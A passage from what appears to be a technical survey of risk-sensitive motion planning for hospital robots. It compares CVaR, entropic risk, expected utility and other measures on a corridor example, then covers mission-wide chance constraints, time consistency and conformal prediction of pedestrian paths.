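Training with CVaR improved the worst rewards, but the robot almost never reached its goal. The design of the reward probably explains this, because a robot that hit someone early lost little to the time penalty, so its reward was poor but not among the very worst. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tail measure can't make up for leaving injury out of the costs, though it is only weak evidence against CVaR as a safety measure. The advantage of prospect theory was also mixed. With 11 to 15 pedestrians, the robot trained with it still reached its goal most often, but its reward at the worst 1% mark was lower than that of the robot trained on the average.

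### The corridor under each measure

| Measure | Pass fast | Pass slowly | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2.995 | 4.32 | 10 | Fast |
| VaR, α = 5% | 1 | 4 | 10 | Fast |
| Average cost, with contact limited to 1% | 2.995 | Not allowed | 10 | Fast |
| Mean-variance, β = 0.01 | 10.9 | 4.37 | 10 | Slowly |
| Squared cost (certainty equivalent) | 28.3 | 4.87 | 10 | Slowly |
| Entropic risk, σ = 0.01 | 24.5 | 4.35 | 10 | Slowly |
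| CVaR, worst 10% | 20.95 | 7.2 | 10 | Slowly |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 4.98 | 4.63 | 10 | Slowly |
| Prospect theory, η = 0.7 | 10.5 | 4.96 | 10 | Slowly |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40.9 | 10.4 | 10 | Wait |
| EVaR, α = 10% | 226 | 15.8 | 10 | Wait |
| Highest cost | 400 | 20 | 10 | Wait |

The value of a measure's parameter can matter as much as which measure is used. CVaR and entropic risk can each produce all three choices, depending on that value. Agreement between measures in this table is weak evidence that passing slowly is right, because a different σ or α would have changed several rows. A designer needs some other reason to prefer one measure, and one approach is to ask what properties any sensible measure should have.

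### Six axioms for a certification agency

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for ρ(X), the deposit that their imagined Robot Certification Agency demands.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it means for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A robot that never costs more never needs a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A certain fee of c adds exactly c |
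| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bX) = bρ(X) for b ≥ 0 | Changing the currency only converts the amount |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) if X and Y rise and fall together | Robots that always fail together get no discount |
| Law invariance | If X and Y have the same distribution, ρ(X) = ρ(Y) | Equal odds of equal costs need equal deposits |

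The average, the highest cost and CVaR satisfy all six. Mean-variance fails most of them, including monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone show why this matters by comparing two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the second is worse in one situation and equal in the rest. With β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, so a robot that minimises mean-variance picks the second. It gives up the chance of a cost of 1 because unusually low costs also add to the variance. According to *Finding Risk-Averse Shortest Path with Time-dependent Stochastic Costs* (2017), VaR, CVaR and expected utility all avoid this mistake.

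VaR fails only subadditivity. Suppose each of two robots has an independent 4% chance of causing a cost of 100. With α at 5%, each robot has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one causes the cost is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 100. An agency that set deposits by VaR would require no deposit from two separate owners but 100 from one owner of both robots.

Majumdar and Pavone's second, more alarming counterexample compares two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. With α at 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR accepts a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. CVaR over the worst 30% is about 2.67 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. Banking regulators reached a similar view of VaR,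 and in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced it with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance, but not the other three. Because entropic risk is not homogeneous, the robot in the corridor switches from passing slowly to waiting if the designer converts all costs from euros to cents but leaves σ at 0.01. Converting σ too prevents this. Doubling every cost of passing fast raises its entropic risk from 24.5 to about 277. That increase would be absurd if only the currency had changed. But homogeneity is less convincing for injury than for an insurance deposit, because a hospital might reasonably think that an accident twice as bad deserves more than twice the caution.

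A law-invariant risk measure depends only on the probability distribution of costs, so it gives the same value whether the risk falls on one frail patient every day or on a different visitor each time. A designer who cares about the difference has to reflect it in the costs or add a separate limit for each person.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity, the axioms that concern spreading risk across activities. They imagine a humanoid whose cost is the sum of two penalties, X for leaning its torso and Y for looking away from a target. The robot cannot control its posture and its gaze as separate tasks, so it is unclear what ρ(X) + ρ(Y) would mean. They ask whether low-level control should drop the two axioms or replace them. The axioms fit better when a hospital decides how many robots to run or which deliveries to combine.

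### Mixtures of tails and sets of distributions

A measure satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. Majumdar and Pavone call these measures distortion risk metrics and recommend them for robots. The average is CVaR over all outcomes, so one such mixture is half the average plus half the CVaR over the worst 5%. In the corridor, this mixture gives 21.9, 7.36 and 10, so the robot passes slowly. Because it includes the average, it also reflects outcomes outside the tail, which oddly have no effect on pure CVaR.

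Measures that satisfy the first four axioms form a larger family, the coherent risk measures, which includes EVaR. Each of them equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(X) = max over Q in the set of E_Q[X]

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which each outcome's probability is at most 1/α times its original value. With α at 10%, the chance of hard contact can rise from 0.5% to 5%, and the average cost of passing fast becomes 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 1 = 20.95, the same figure as before.

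Minimising CVaR therefore prepares a robot for bad luck under the stated odds and also for odds worse than stated, a property called distributional robustness. *RAP* (2022) uses this property to protect a robot from errors in its model of how people move. In the corridor, the designer could choose α by estimating how wrong the predictions might be. If hard contacts could be up to ten times as common as estimated, a tail fraction of 10% covers the error.

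As Akella and colleagues note, this protection covers only distributions that give zero probability to anything the original model rules out. If the predictor gives zero probability to a person turning back, CVaR will ignore that possibility at any tail fraction. CVaR also allows the same factor of error in every outcome's probability, although a robot may have observed thousands of uneventful passes and only two contacts, which makes its estimate for contacts less reliable.

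Entropic risk has a similar interpretation, but with a penalty instead of a fixed set of distributions. It equals the maximum over Q of E_Q[X] − (1/σ) × D(Q‖P), where D is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q departs from the original distribution P. For passing fast at σ = 0.01, the maximizing Q raises the chance of hard contact to about 21%. The average cost under this Q is 86.2, and subtracting the penalty of 61.7 gives an entropic risk of 24.5. The penalty does not necessarily reflect how much uncertainty remains given the data. *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions* (2016) compares entropic risk with a measure built from the data and finds that the two generally agree only when the models are Gaussian with an uncertain mean.

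### The case for expected utility

Defenders of expected utility see no need for a special measure, because a well-chosen utility can already penalise injury as heavily as anyone likes. Squared costs were enough to make the robot pass slowly, and a steeper function would make it wait. The cost of a hard contact could also include what a simple scale leaves out, such as lost trust or the fact that the robot could have avoided the harm.

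They can also cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Three of the axioms require that the person can compare any two options, ranks them without cycles and has no infinitely strong preferences. The fourth, independence, says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, if the gambles are otherwise identical.

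CVaR breaks independence, and the corridor shows how. Facing a person, a robot that minimises CVaR over the worst 5% waits, because 10 is less than 10.4. Now suppose that it has to choose a plan before it reaches the corner, when there is an even chance that the corridor is empty and the trip costs 1 either way. The CVaR of a plan to wait for anyone it meets is still 10. The CVaR of a plan to pass slowly is:

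(0.01 × 20 + 0.04 × 4) / 0.05 = 7.2

The robot now chooses to pass slowly, although nothing about the meeting has changed. When only half of the trips involve a meeting, the worst 5% of trips are the worst 10% of meetings, so including trips through an empty corridor makes the robot less cautious.

Worse, minimizing CVaR would lead the robot to refuse free information about whether a person is around the corner. If it looks before choosing, it will wait whenever it sees someone, and that plan has a CVaR of 10. Committing to pass slowly without looking has a CVaR of 7.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such refusals among the standard objections to theories that drop independence, along with plans that the decision maker later wants to abandon.

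Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, explains that CVaR resembles an expected utility with a kink at a threshold. Costs below the threshold make no difference, and each unit above it counts 1/α times. But the threshold is the VaR, which changes with the distribution of costs. With α at 10%, a cost of 20 counts as 164 if the robot passes slowly and 191 if it passes fast. An expected-utility maximiser would value the same outcome equally under both actions.

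A hospital fleet makes thousands of similar decisions, so its total cost will be close to the average cost per meeting multiplied by the number of meetings. Over 1,000 meetings, waiting costs 10,000 and passing slowly costs about 4,320. A hospital whose robots wait because of the worst 5% of outcomes accepts 5,680 in extra cost to avoid 20 light contacts that it values at 20 each. If the hospital thinks this is worthwhile, it probably set the cost of a light contact too low.

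### Replies from the other side

The first reply is that intelligent people break independence too, and some philosophers think they are right to. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Street shows that an equal mixture of the average and the CVaR over the worst 2% fits both, although pure CVaR doesn't. This supports such mixtures as descriptions of how people choose, but it is a weaker reason to use them in robots, which don't have regret to avoid or peace of mind to protect.

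Another difficulty with expected utility is that a single function represents both how bad an outcome is and how much the decision maker dislikes risk. A hospital may think that two broken wrists are twice as bad as one and still want extra protection against a bad year. Under expected utility, it can only express this by counting two broken wrists as more than twice as bad as one. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under expected utility, someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Exponential utility is especially prone to such extreme caution because its risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. A designer can avoid this with a function that bends sharply only at injury, but must then justify where it bends.

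The best reply concerns unknown odds. In the earlier case, the chance of hard contact could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. An expected-utility maximiser that treats every value as equally likely acts as if the chance were certain to be the average, 0.6%. The average cost of passing fast is then 3.39, so the robot still passes fast. A coherent measure can account for the uncertainty itself by using the 1% figure, and the robot then passes slowly.

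The two sides are closer than they may seem. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) shows that a limit on CVaR corresponds to a utility with loss aversion, in which losses count more than equal gains, once the threshold becomes a variable with its own penalty. The two sides also agree about much of what caution involves. De Giorgi and Mahmoud explain in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) that disliking risk and preferring to spread it are the same thing under expected utility. The two can differ under rank-dependent utility.

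The choice therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the costs and probabilities. If the costs fairly reflect the harm and the probabilities come from plenty of relevant data, the argument for expected utility is stronger, and a tail measure mainly adds delay. If the probabilities are doubtful, as they usually are for rare contacts with people, a coherent measure offers protection that a utility function does not.

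### Matching the measure to the task

Akella and colleagues conclude that each measure is useful in some situations, and Chapman lists which measure suits which application as a question for further research. The guide below is a judgement based on the arguments above, and experiments have tested little of it directly.

| Task | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes, where the costs are delay and energy | Average cost | Keep serious injury out of the trade-off |
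| Limiting one definite event, such as any contact with a frail patient | Chance constraint | Define the event narrowly enough to separate a touch from a blow |
| Choosing speed and distance near people, where harm varies in severity | CVaR, or a mixture of CVaR and the average | Check how the choice changes with the tail fraction |
| Smooth control with small, roughly bell-shaped errors | Entropic risk | Rescale σ whenever the cost units change |
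| Tracking a path under disturbances with firm limits | Highest cost | Confirm that the limits hold in use |
| Acting on predictions from little data | Highest average over a set of plausible distributions | Include behaviour that the predictor rules out |
| Modelling how people choose | Prospect theory or rank-dependent utility | A good description of people may be a poor rule for a robot |

We omit mean-variance and VaR because entropic risk and CVaR serve similar purposes without their worst errors. Mean-variance is still a reasonable approximation when σ is small and no outcome is extreme.

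A designer can also minimise one measure while limiting another. Suppose the robot minimises its average cost but must keep the CVaR over the worst 10% at or below 10. Passing fast exceeds the limit at 20.95, passing slowly meets it at 7.2, and waiting just meets it. The robot passes slowly, because that has a lower average cost than waiting, at 4.32. If the designer applies the same limit to the worst 5%, passing slowly exceeds it by 0.4 and the robot has to wait. When such a small difference decides the action, the designer should recheck the estimates of cost and probability before choosing a tail fraction.

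## Applying a risk limit over many decisions

A robot that replans 20 times a second makes 576,000 plans in an eight-hour shift, so a designer who sets a risk limit must specify the period it covers. In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) distinguish a stage-wise limit, which caps the chance of a violation at each time step, from a mission-wide limit, which caps the chance of any violation during the whole job. They avoid the popular term "joint chance constraint" because researchers have used it for both of these and for a limit on a single plan. A "joint limit of 5%" could therefore mean 5% per time step, per plan or per delivery.

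### From one step to a whole plan

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of collision. The chance of at least one collision during the plan depends on how the collisions at different steps are related.

| Relation between failures | Calculation | Chance over the plan |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 5% | 5% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.95²⁰ | 64% |
| No two ever occur in the same plan | 20 × 5% | 100% |

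The last row is the worst case, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound, or Boole's inequality).

With pedestrians, the actual risk usually falls between the first two rows, because someone who is in the way now will probably still be there a fifth of a second later. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues measured this effect in simulation in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023). Their robot moved among four pedestrians, and each of its plans covered four seconds in 20 steps. With a limit of 5% at each step for each pedestrian, the chance of collision over a single plan reached 12.7%. That is far below 64%, but about two and a half times the 5% a reader might expect.

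### Dividing a budget among the steps

Designers can use the union bound to divide a plan's risk limit among its steps. If the limits on the steps add up to 5%, the risk over the whole plan is at most 5%, whether or not failures at different steps are correlated. Dividing 5% equally over 20 steps gives each step a limit of 0.25%.

Dividing the risk limit equally among decisions is rarely the most efficient choice. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a racing driver whose probability of hitting the wall must be at most 0.1% over the race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere. Choosing how to divide the risk is called risk allocation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online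 Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a controller that allocates risk while running.

If position errors follow a bell curve, each step's share of the budget translates into a distance. The figures below assume a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

| Part of the plan | Equal split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps at a corner | 0.25% each, margin 0.56 m | 1% each, margin 0.47 m |
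| 16 other steps | 0.25% each, margin 0.56 m | 0.0625% each, margin 0.65 m |
| Total risk, at most | 5% | 5% |

Risk allocation moves risk to wherever it saves the most time. In a hospital, that may be a blind corner, where a patient has the least chance to react. A designer who uses risk allocation near people should probably also cap the risk at any one step.

Researchers disagree about how much the union bound overestimates risk. Ono and colleagues consider the overestimate small in most practical problems, because a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others. If failures are independent, a budget of 1% gives a true risk only slightly below 1%. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) objects that the bound ignores correlation and so becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. Doubling the number of steps to 40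 over the same four seconds halves the risk allowed at each step, although the danger has not changed.

The pedestrian simulations support the second view. When de Groot and colleagues cut the per-step limit from 5% to 0.25%, the highest risk over a plan was 0.69%, about a seventh of the 5% budget. Their own planner, which limits the risk of the whole plan directly by sampling complete pedestrian paths, reached 1.13%, also well below 5%. The two planners performed about equally well among four pedestrians. Among eight, the designer has to divide the budget by person as well as by step. The planner that did so reached 0.16%, while the direct method reached 1.28% and was significantly faster. Every planner had the true distribution of pedestrian movement, which a hospital robot would not have.

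### A limit met later and broken now

A robot that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) can assess the same plan differently as it learns more. Suppose a plan leads to one of two equally likely situations, each with three equally likely costs, and the designer limits the CVaR, here the average cost over the worst two-thirds of outcomes, to 10.

| When the robot judges | Possible costs | CVaR over the worst two-thirds |
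|---|---|---|
| Later, in situation A | 20, 0, 0 | (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 |
| Later, in situation B | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Now, before it knows which | 20, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | (20 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 12.5 |

The plan will meet the limit whichever situation arises, yet the robot must reject it now. Majumdar and Pavone use a similar example to show that applying a risk measure to the total cost can lead to irrational decisions. Doing so breaks time consistency, the requirement that if one plan is judged no riskier than another in every possible next situation, it is also judged no riskier now. In both later situations, this plan is exactly as risky as one that always costs 10, but at the start it is judged riskier.

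In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) discuss a theorem that explains the difference. The four worst outcomes at the start include one of the three from A and all three from B. To agree with its first assessment, the robot would later have to judge A by its worst third, which gives 20, and B by its average, which gives 10. A supplies a quarter of the tail and B three-quarters, so the result is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5. A robot that uses the worst two-thirds in both situations calculates a different quantity from the one it calculated at the start.

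The blind corner in the previous section showed the same problem in reverse, because the robot planned to pass slowly but waited once it saw someone. Neither the average cost nor entropic risk ever causes such reversals. At σ = 0.1, entropic risk is 11.4 in A, 10 in B and 10.7 at the start. The value at the start always lies between the later ones, so a limit met in both A and B is also met at the start.

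### Nesting one-step measures

One remedy is to apply the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. If Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ are the costs at three successive steps, the nested risk is:

Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂))

Here ρ₁ gives the risk of the last cost as the robot will assess it after the second step, and ρ₀ gives the risk of all future costs as assessed now. In the example, the inner calculation gives 10 in both situations, so the outer one also gives 10 and the plan is acceptable throughout. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) credits Andrzej Ruszczyński with the 2010 proof that time-consistent measures have this nested form under certain conditions. A designer can therefore build a time-consistent measure just by choosing the one-step measures. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015)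 uses such a measure to limit risk while the controller minimises a different objective.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for sequences of decisions, but they admit that the result is harder to interpret than the risk of a total. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) likewise calls nested measures "typically hard to interpret". Passing slowly in the corridor shows why. Each pass has a 2% chance of a light contact and a CVaR of 7.2 over the worst 10%. For 100 independent passes, the three figures are:

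| Measure of total cost | Value | Equivalent number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 432 | 2 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of totals | 475 | 4.7 |
| Nested CVaR, worst 10% at each pass | 720 | 20 |

The nested figure corresponds to a day with 20 contacts, which has a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the 2% is right. But nesting isn't always the more cautious choice. In the earlier example, the nested risk was 10 while the CVaR of the total was 12.5, so a limit on nested risk doesn't guarantee the same limit on the total.

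The figure of 720 is easier to defend if the 2% might be wrong. An engineer who underestimates the chance of contact by a factor of ten makes that error at every pass, and the expected number of contacts is then 20. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, note that nested measures are closely related to planning for the worst plausible odds separately for each state and action. Nesting makes more sense as protection against persistently wrong predictions than against bad luck.

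Time consistency is a weak reason to prefer one policy over another. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes any policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs one-step risk measures that make it time-consistent. The designer therefore still needs reasons for choosing those measures.

### Keeping track of the running cost

The other remedy keeps the CVaR of the total cost, which is easy to explain, and gives the robot a memory of the cost so far. As the previous section showed, software can calculate CVaR by choosing a threshold z and averaging the excess above it. Chávez and Li fix z and charge each step for how much it increases that excess:

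charge = (max(x + c − z, 0) − max(x − z, 0)) / α

Here x is the running cost and c is the cost of the step. Over a whole trip, the charges add up to the total excess divided by α, so the planner can use ordinary methods to minimize the average charge. It then repeats this for other values of z and keeps the best result. Chávez and Li prove that the resulting policy needs no information about the past except the running cost.

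With the threshold z at 10 and α at two-thirds, a step that costs 5 incurs no charge if the running cost is 2, a charge of 4.5 if it is 8, and 7.5 if it is 12. A robot whose running cost is low after the morning may therefore take risks in the afternoon that it would have avoided had the cost been higher. Once the running cost passes the threshold, the robot minimises the average remaining cost, with no extra weight on the tail. This may suit a limit on delay for one delivery, but it is hard to justify to a patient in the corridor, whose danger does not depend on what happened that morning. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a decision should not depend on scenarios that the robot knows can no longer occur, and a threshold fixed at the start breaks that rule.

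The method also takes more computing, as Wang and Chapman point out, because the planner must compute an action for every combination of state and running cost. Researchers tried to reduce this computation by tracking the tail fraction instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this popular shortcut can give a worse policy no matter how finely the software divides the range. Godbout and Durand then proved that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting tail fraction. They advise training a separate policy for each level of caution.

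### How replanning renews the budget

All of this assumes that the robot keeps to a single risk budget. In model predictive control, each new plan usually gets a new budget. Suppose a trip has ten stretches, and before each one the robot plans the rest of the trip with a collision risk of at most 5%. Taking the risk early saves the most time, so every plan puts the full 5% in the next stretch and none later. Every plan meets its limit, but the chance of a collision during the trip is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

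Replanning can also make a robot much safer than the risk predicted for each plan would imply. Most of the predicted risk in a four-second plan comes from its later steps, where predictions are vague, and the robot will usually have better information before it reaches them. De Groot and colleagues say that the planner with a 5% limit at every step "relies on updates of the controller to remain safe". This may work well, but the limit on each plan does not measure how safe the robot is with replanning.

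It can be impossible to keep the remaining trip 95% safe at every moment, because someone may step out and leave no action that safe. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) shows that if a policy is 95% safe at the start, its chance of finishing safely stays at least 95% on average over the trips that have been safe so far, although it may fall lower on a particular trip. The paper's rule compares each new plan with the old one from the robot's current position, and requires the new plan's chance of finishing safely to be at least γ times the old plan's, where γ is at most 1. The safety of the whole trip is then at least the first plan's safety multiplied by all the γs. If the first plan is 97% safe and the target is 95%, each of 19 later plans may lower the chance of finishing safely by about 0.11%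 relative to the old plan's.

The robot can always obey this rule by keeping its old plan. But the guarantee holds only on average over many trips. If a person steps out and the old plan's chance of finishing safely drops to 60%, the rule accepts a new plan that is little better than 60% safe. The method also requires each plan to extend to the end of the job, and Wang and Gros demonstrated it only on a linear system. In 2022 they knew of no stochastic MPC method that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide limit.

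*Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee, which covers a run of N steps with replanning, provided every new planning problem has a solution. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, divide a risk budget among obstacles and time steps and switch to a different kind of plan when the predicted risk exceeds the budget. They state that their certificate covers only the plan being evaluated, not the robot's behaviour over time. In a simulated corridor where predictions got worse along the way, the robot came too close to an obstacle in 2 of 100 runs of up to a minute, compared with 12 when it used only a safety filter. At 2% per run, 480 runs would produce about ten such failures, though the researchers designed the corridor to be difficult.

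### From one plan to a full day

An eight-hour shift contains 7,200 four-second periods. If the robot carried out every plan in full and each had a 5% chance of collision, it would collide about 360 times per shift. The real number should be far lower, but limiting each plan's risk to 5% doesn't guarantee that.

Choosing a risk limit for the whole shift and working back to each step is more useful. Under the earlier assumptions of 30 meetings an hour and one permitted contact per 30,000 meetings, an eight-hour shift has 240 meetings, and the permitted chance of contact is 0.8%. Splitting this equally over 144,000 steps of 0.2 seconds would allow a chance of about 6 in 100 million per step, which requires a margin of 5.3 standard deviations on a bell curve. Nobody has enough data on pedestrians to trust a bell curve that far out. Most of those steps also pass in empty corridors, so it makes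 more sense to give each meeting its own risk limit and divide that among its steps.

At the earlier rate of one contact per 1,000 crossings of the safety margin, the robot is allowed to cross the margin in one meeting out of 30, or 3.3%. This is close to the familiar 5%, but it applies to the whole meeting, and the robot makes 200 plans in a ten-second meeting.

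## Predicting people and calibrating the predictions

When a robot meets a person in a corridor, its risk limit is only as reliable as its forecast of where the person will be. The forecast needs a predicted path and an accurate estimate of how wrong that path may be. Engineers can predict the path in several ways, and many now estimate the error with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

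### Three kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor assumes that people keep walking as they are now. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses this constant-velocity rule for pedestrians on straight paths:

predicted position = current position + velocity × time ahead

According to *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), many MPC planners still rely on this rule or similar shortcuts. *SANDO* (2026), which describes a planner for robots among moving obstacles, gives a good reason for ignoring acceleration. An error δv in the measured velocity shifts the prediction by δv × t, while an error δa in the acceleration shifts it by ½ × δa × t². Four seconds ahead, a velocity error of 0.2 m/s shifts the prediction by 0.8 metres, while an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² shifts it by 4 metres. Acceleration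 errors also tend to be large, because the robot has to estimate acceleration from small changes in position.

Constant velocity gives one path and no odds. A Gaussian mixture gives several possible positions, each with a weight w, a centre μ and a spread Σ:

p(y) = w₁ × N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂ × N(y; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

N is a bell curve, and each curve can represent one thing the person might do. The designer has to include enough curves and assume that the errors around each centre are bell-shaped.

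Learned generative predictors drop the second of these assumptions. Engineers train a neural network on recorded walks, and it then generates as many sample futures as the planner needs. In *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) used Trajectron++, a network with a hidden variable that takes a fixed number of values, each representing a type of behaviour. Their planner minimised entropic risk over the samples, and in simulation it steered a robot through the recorded paths of more than 50 pedestrians at once.

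Sampling can miss rare behaviour. If a walker has a 2% chance of turning back, 20 independent samples will all miss it two times in three. The planner would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

### Passing on the left or the right

Suppose a person walks straight towards the robot in a corridor and is equally likely to pass on either side. When they draw level with the robot, they will be about 0.8 metres to the left or right of the corridor's centre line, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres on each side. A designer could describe their position with two branches, one for each side, or fit a single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance.

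| Where the walker will be | Two branches | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 m of the centre line | 0.6% | 28% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 m to the left | 34% | 12% |

The single curve puts the most danger in the middle, where the walker will almost never be, and understates the danger on each side by nearly two-thirds. A robot that planned with it might keep close to one wall and meet the walker there half the time. With two branches, the robot can treat both sides as risky and slow down until the walker chooses one. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) gives the same choice of side as an example of why human behaviour doesn't fit the usual Gaussian assumption, and adds that what people do next also depends on the interaction so far.

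### How the robot's own motion changes the forecast

The walker is also watching the robot. If the robot moves to its right early, the walker will probably take the other side, so the two branches are no longer equally likely. A predictor that doesn't account for the robot can't represent this change.

One remedy is to give the predictor the robot's plan as an input. For each candidate path, the predictor forecasts what people would do if the robot followed it, and the planner scores the path against that forecast. Trajectron++ can make such forecasts, and Nishimura and colleagues report that using them significantly improved both safety and efficiency in an experiment with a real robot.

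Data for such predictors are scarce because the standard pedestrian recordings, ETH/UCY, contain no robots. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) therefore also used pedestrian paths that a mobile robot recorded on a university campus in Linz, and gave the network the robot's path as well.

Conditioning the forecast on the robot's plan can make driving fast look safer than it is. If people in the data usually stepped aside for a fast robot, the forecast will show them stepping aside again. The robot would then be relying on whoever is in front of it to notice and move, but that person might be looking at a phone or unable to move quickly. A cautious designer can keep one branch of the forecast in which the person does not react at all, and give it a weight that no plan can reduce.

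*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) builds a similar precaution into the policy itself. The designers start with a conservative policy trained as if pedestrians ignored the robot. They keep that policy fixed and add a learned correction that depends on how much nearby people have been responding to the robot.

### From past errors to a region

However the robot predicts a path, the designer needs to know how far off it may be. Conformal prediction works this out from past errors, without assuming a bell curve or anything else about the predictor. The procedure has four steps:

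1. Run the predictor on recorded walks that it was not trained on, and measure the distance between each predicted position and the true one.
2. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ, and take the error with rank (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

Suppose nine recorded walks gave these errors, in metres, for predictions two seconds ahead: 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.90.

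| Target coverage | Rank | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 × 0.80 = 8 | 0.55 m |
| 90% | 10 × 0.90 = 9 | 0.90 m |
| 95% | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10 | No finite radius |

If the new walk is like the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. Coverage of 95% would need a tenth old error, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite radius. A finite radius at 95% requires at least 19 errors.

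In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the planner requires the distance between the robot's centre and the person's predicted position to be at least the sum of their two radii and the conformal radius. For example, if a robot and a person each have a radius of 0.4 metres, and the robot is against one wall of a 2.4-metre-wide corridor while the person's centre is 0.5 metres from the other, their centres are 1.5 metres apart. At 80% coverage the required distance is 1.35 metres and the robot may pass, but at 90% it is 1.70 metres and the robot has to wait.

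A good predictor still matters, because calibration gives a poor one the right coverage but may make its regions too large to be useful. For the walker who may pass on either side, a predictor that gives only the average position needs a radius of about 1.06 metres for 90% coverage, and one that always predicts the left side needs 1.77 metres. If the predictor gives both branches and the designer measures each error from the nearer one, a radius of 0.33 metres around each is enough. The shape of the regions also matters. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses, and a later section covers this method together with the paper's training scheme.

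### What the coverage figure promises

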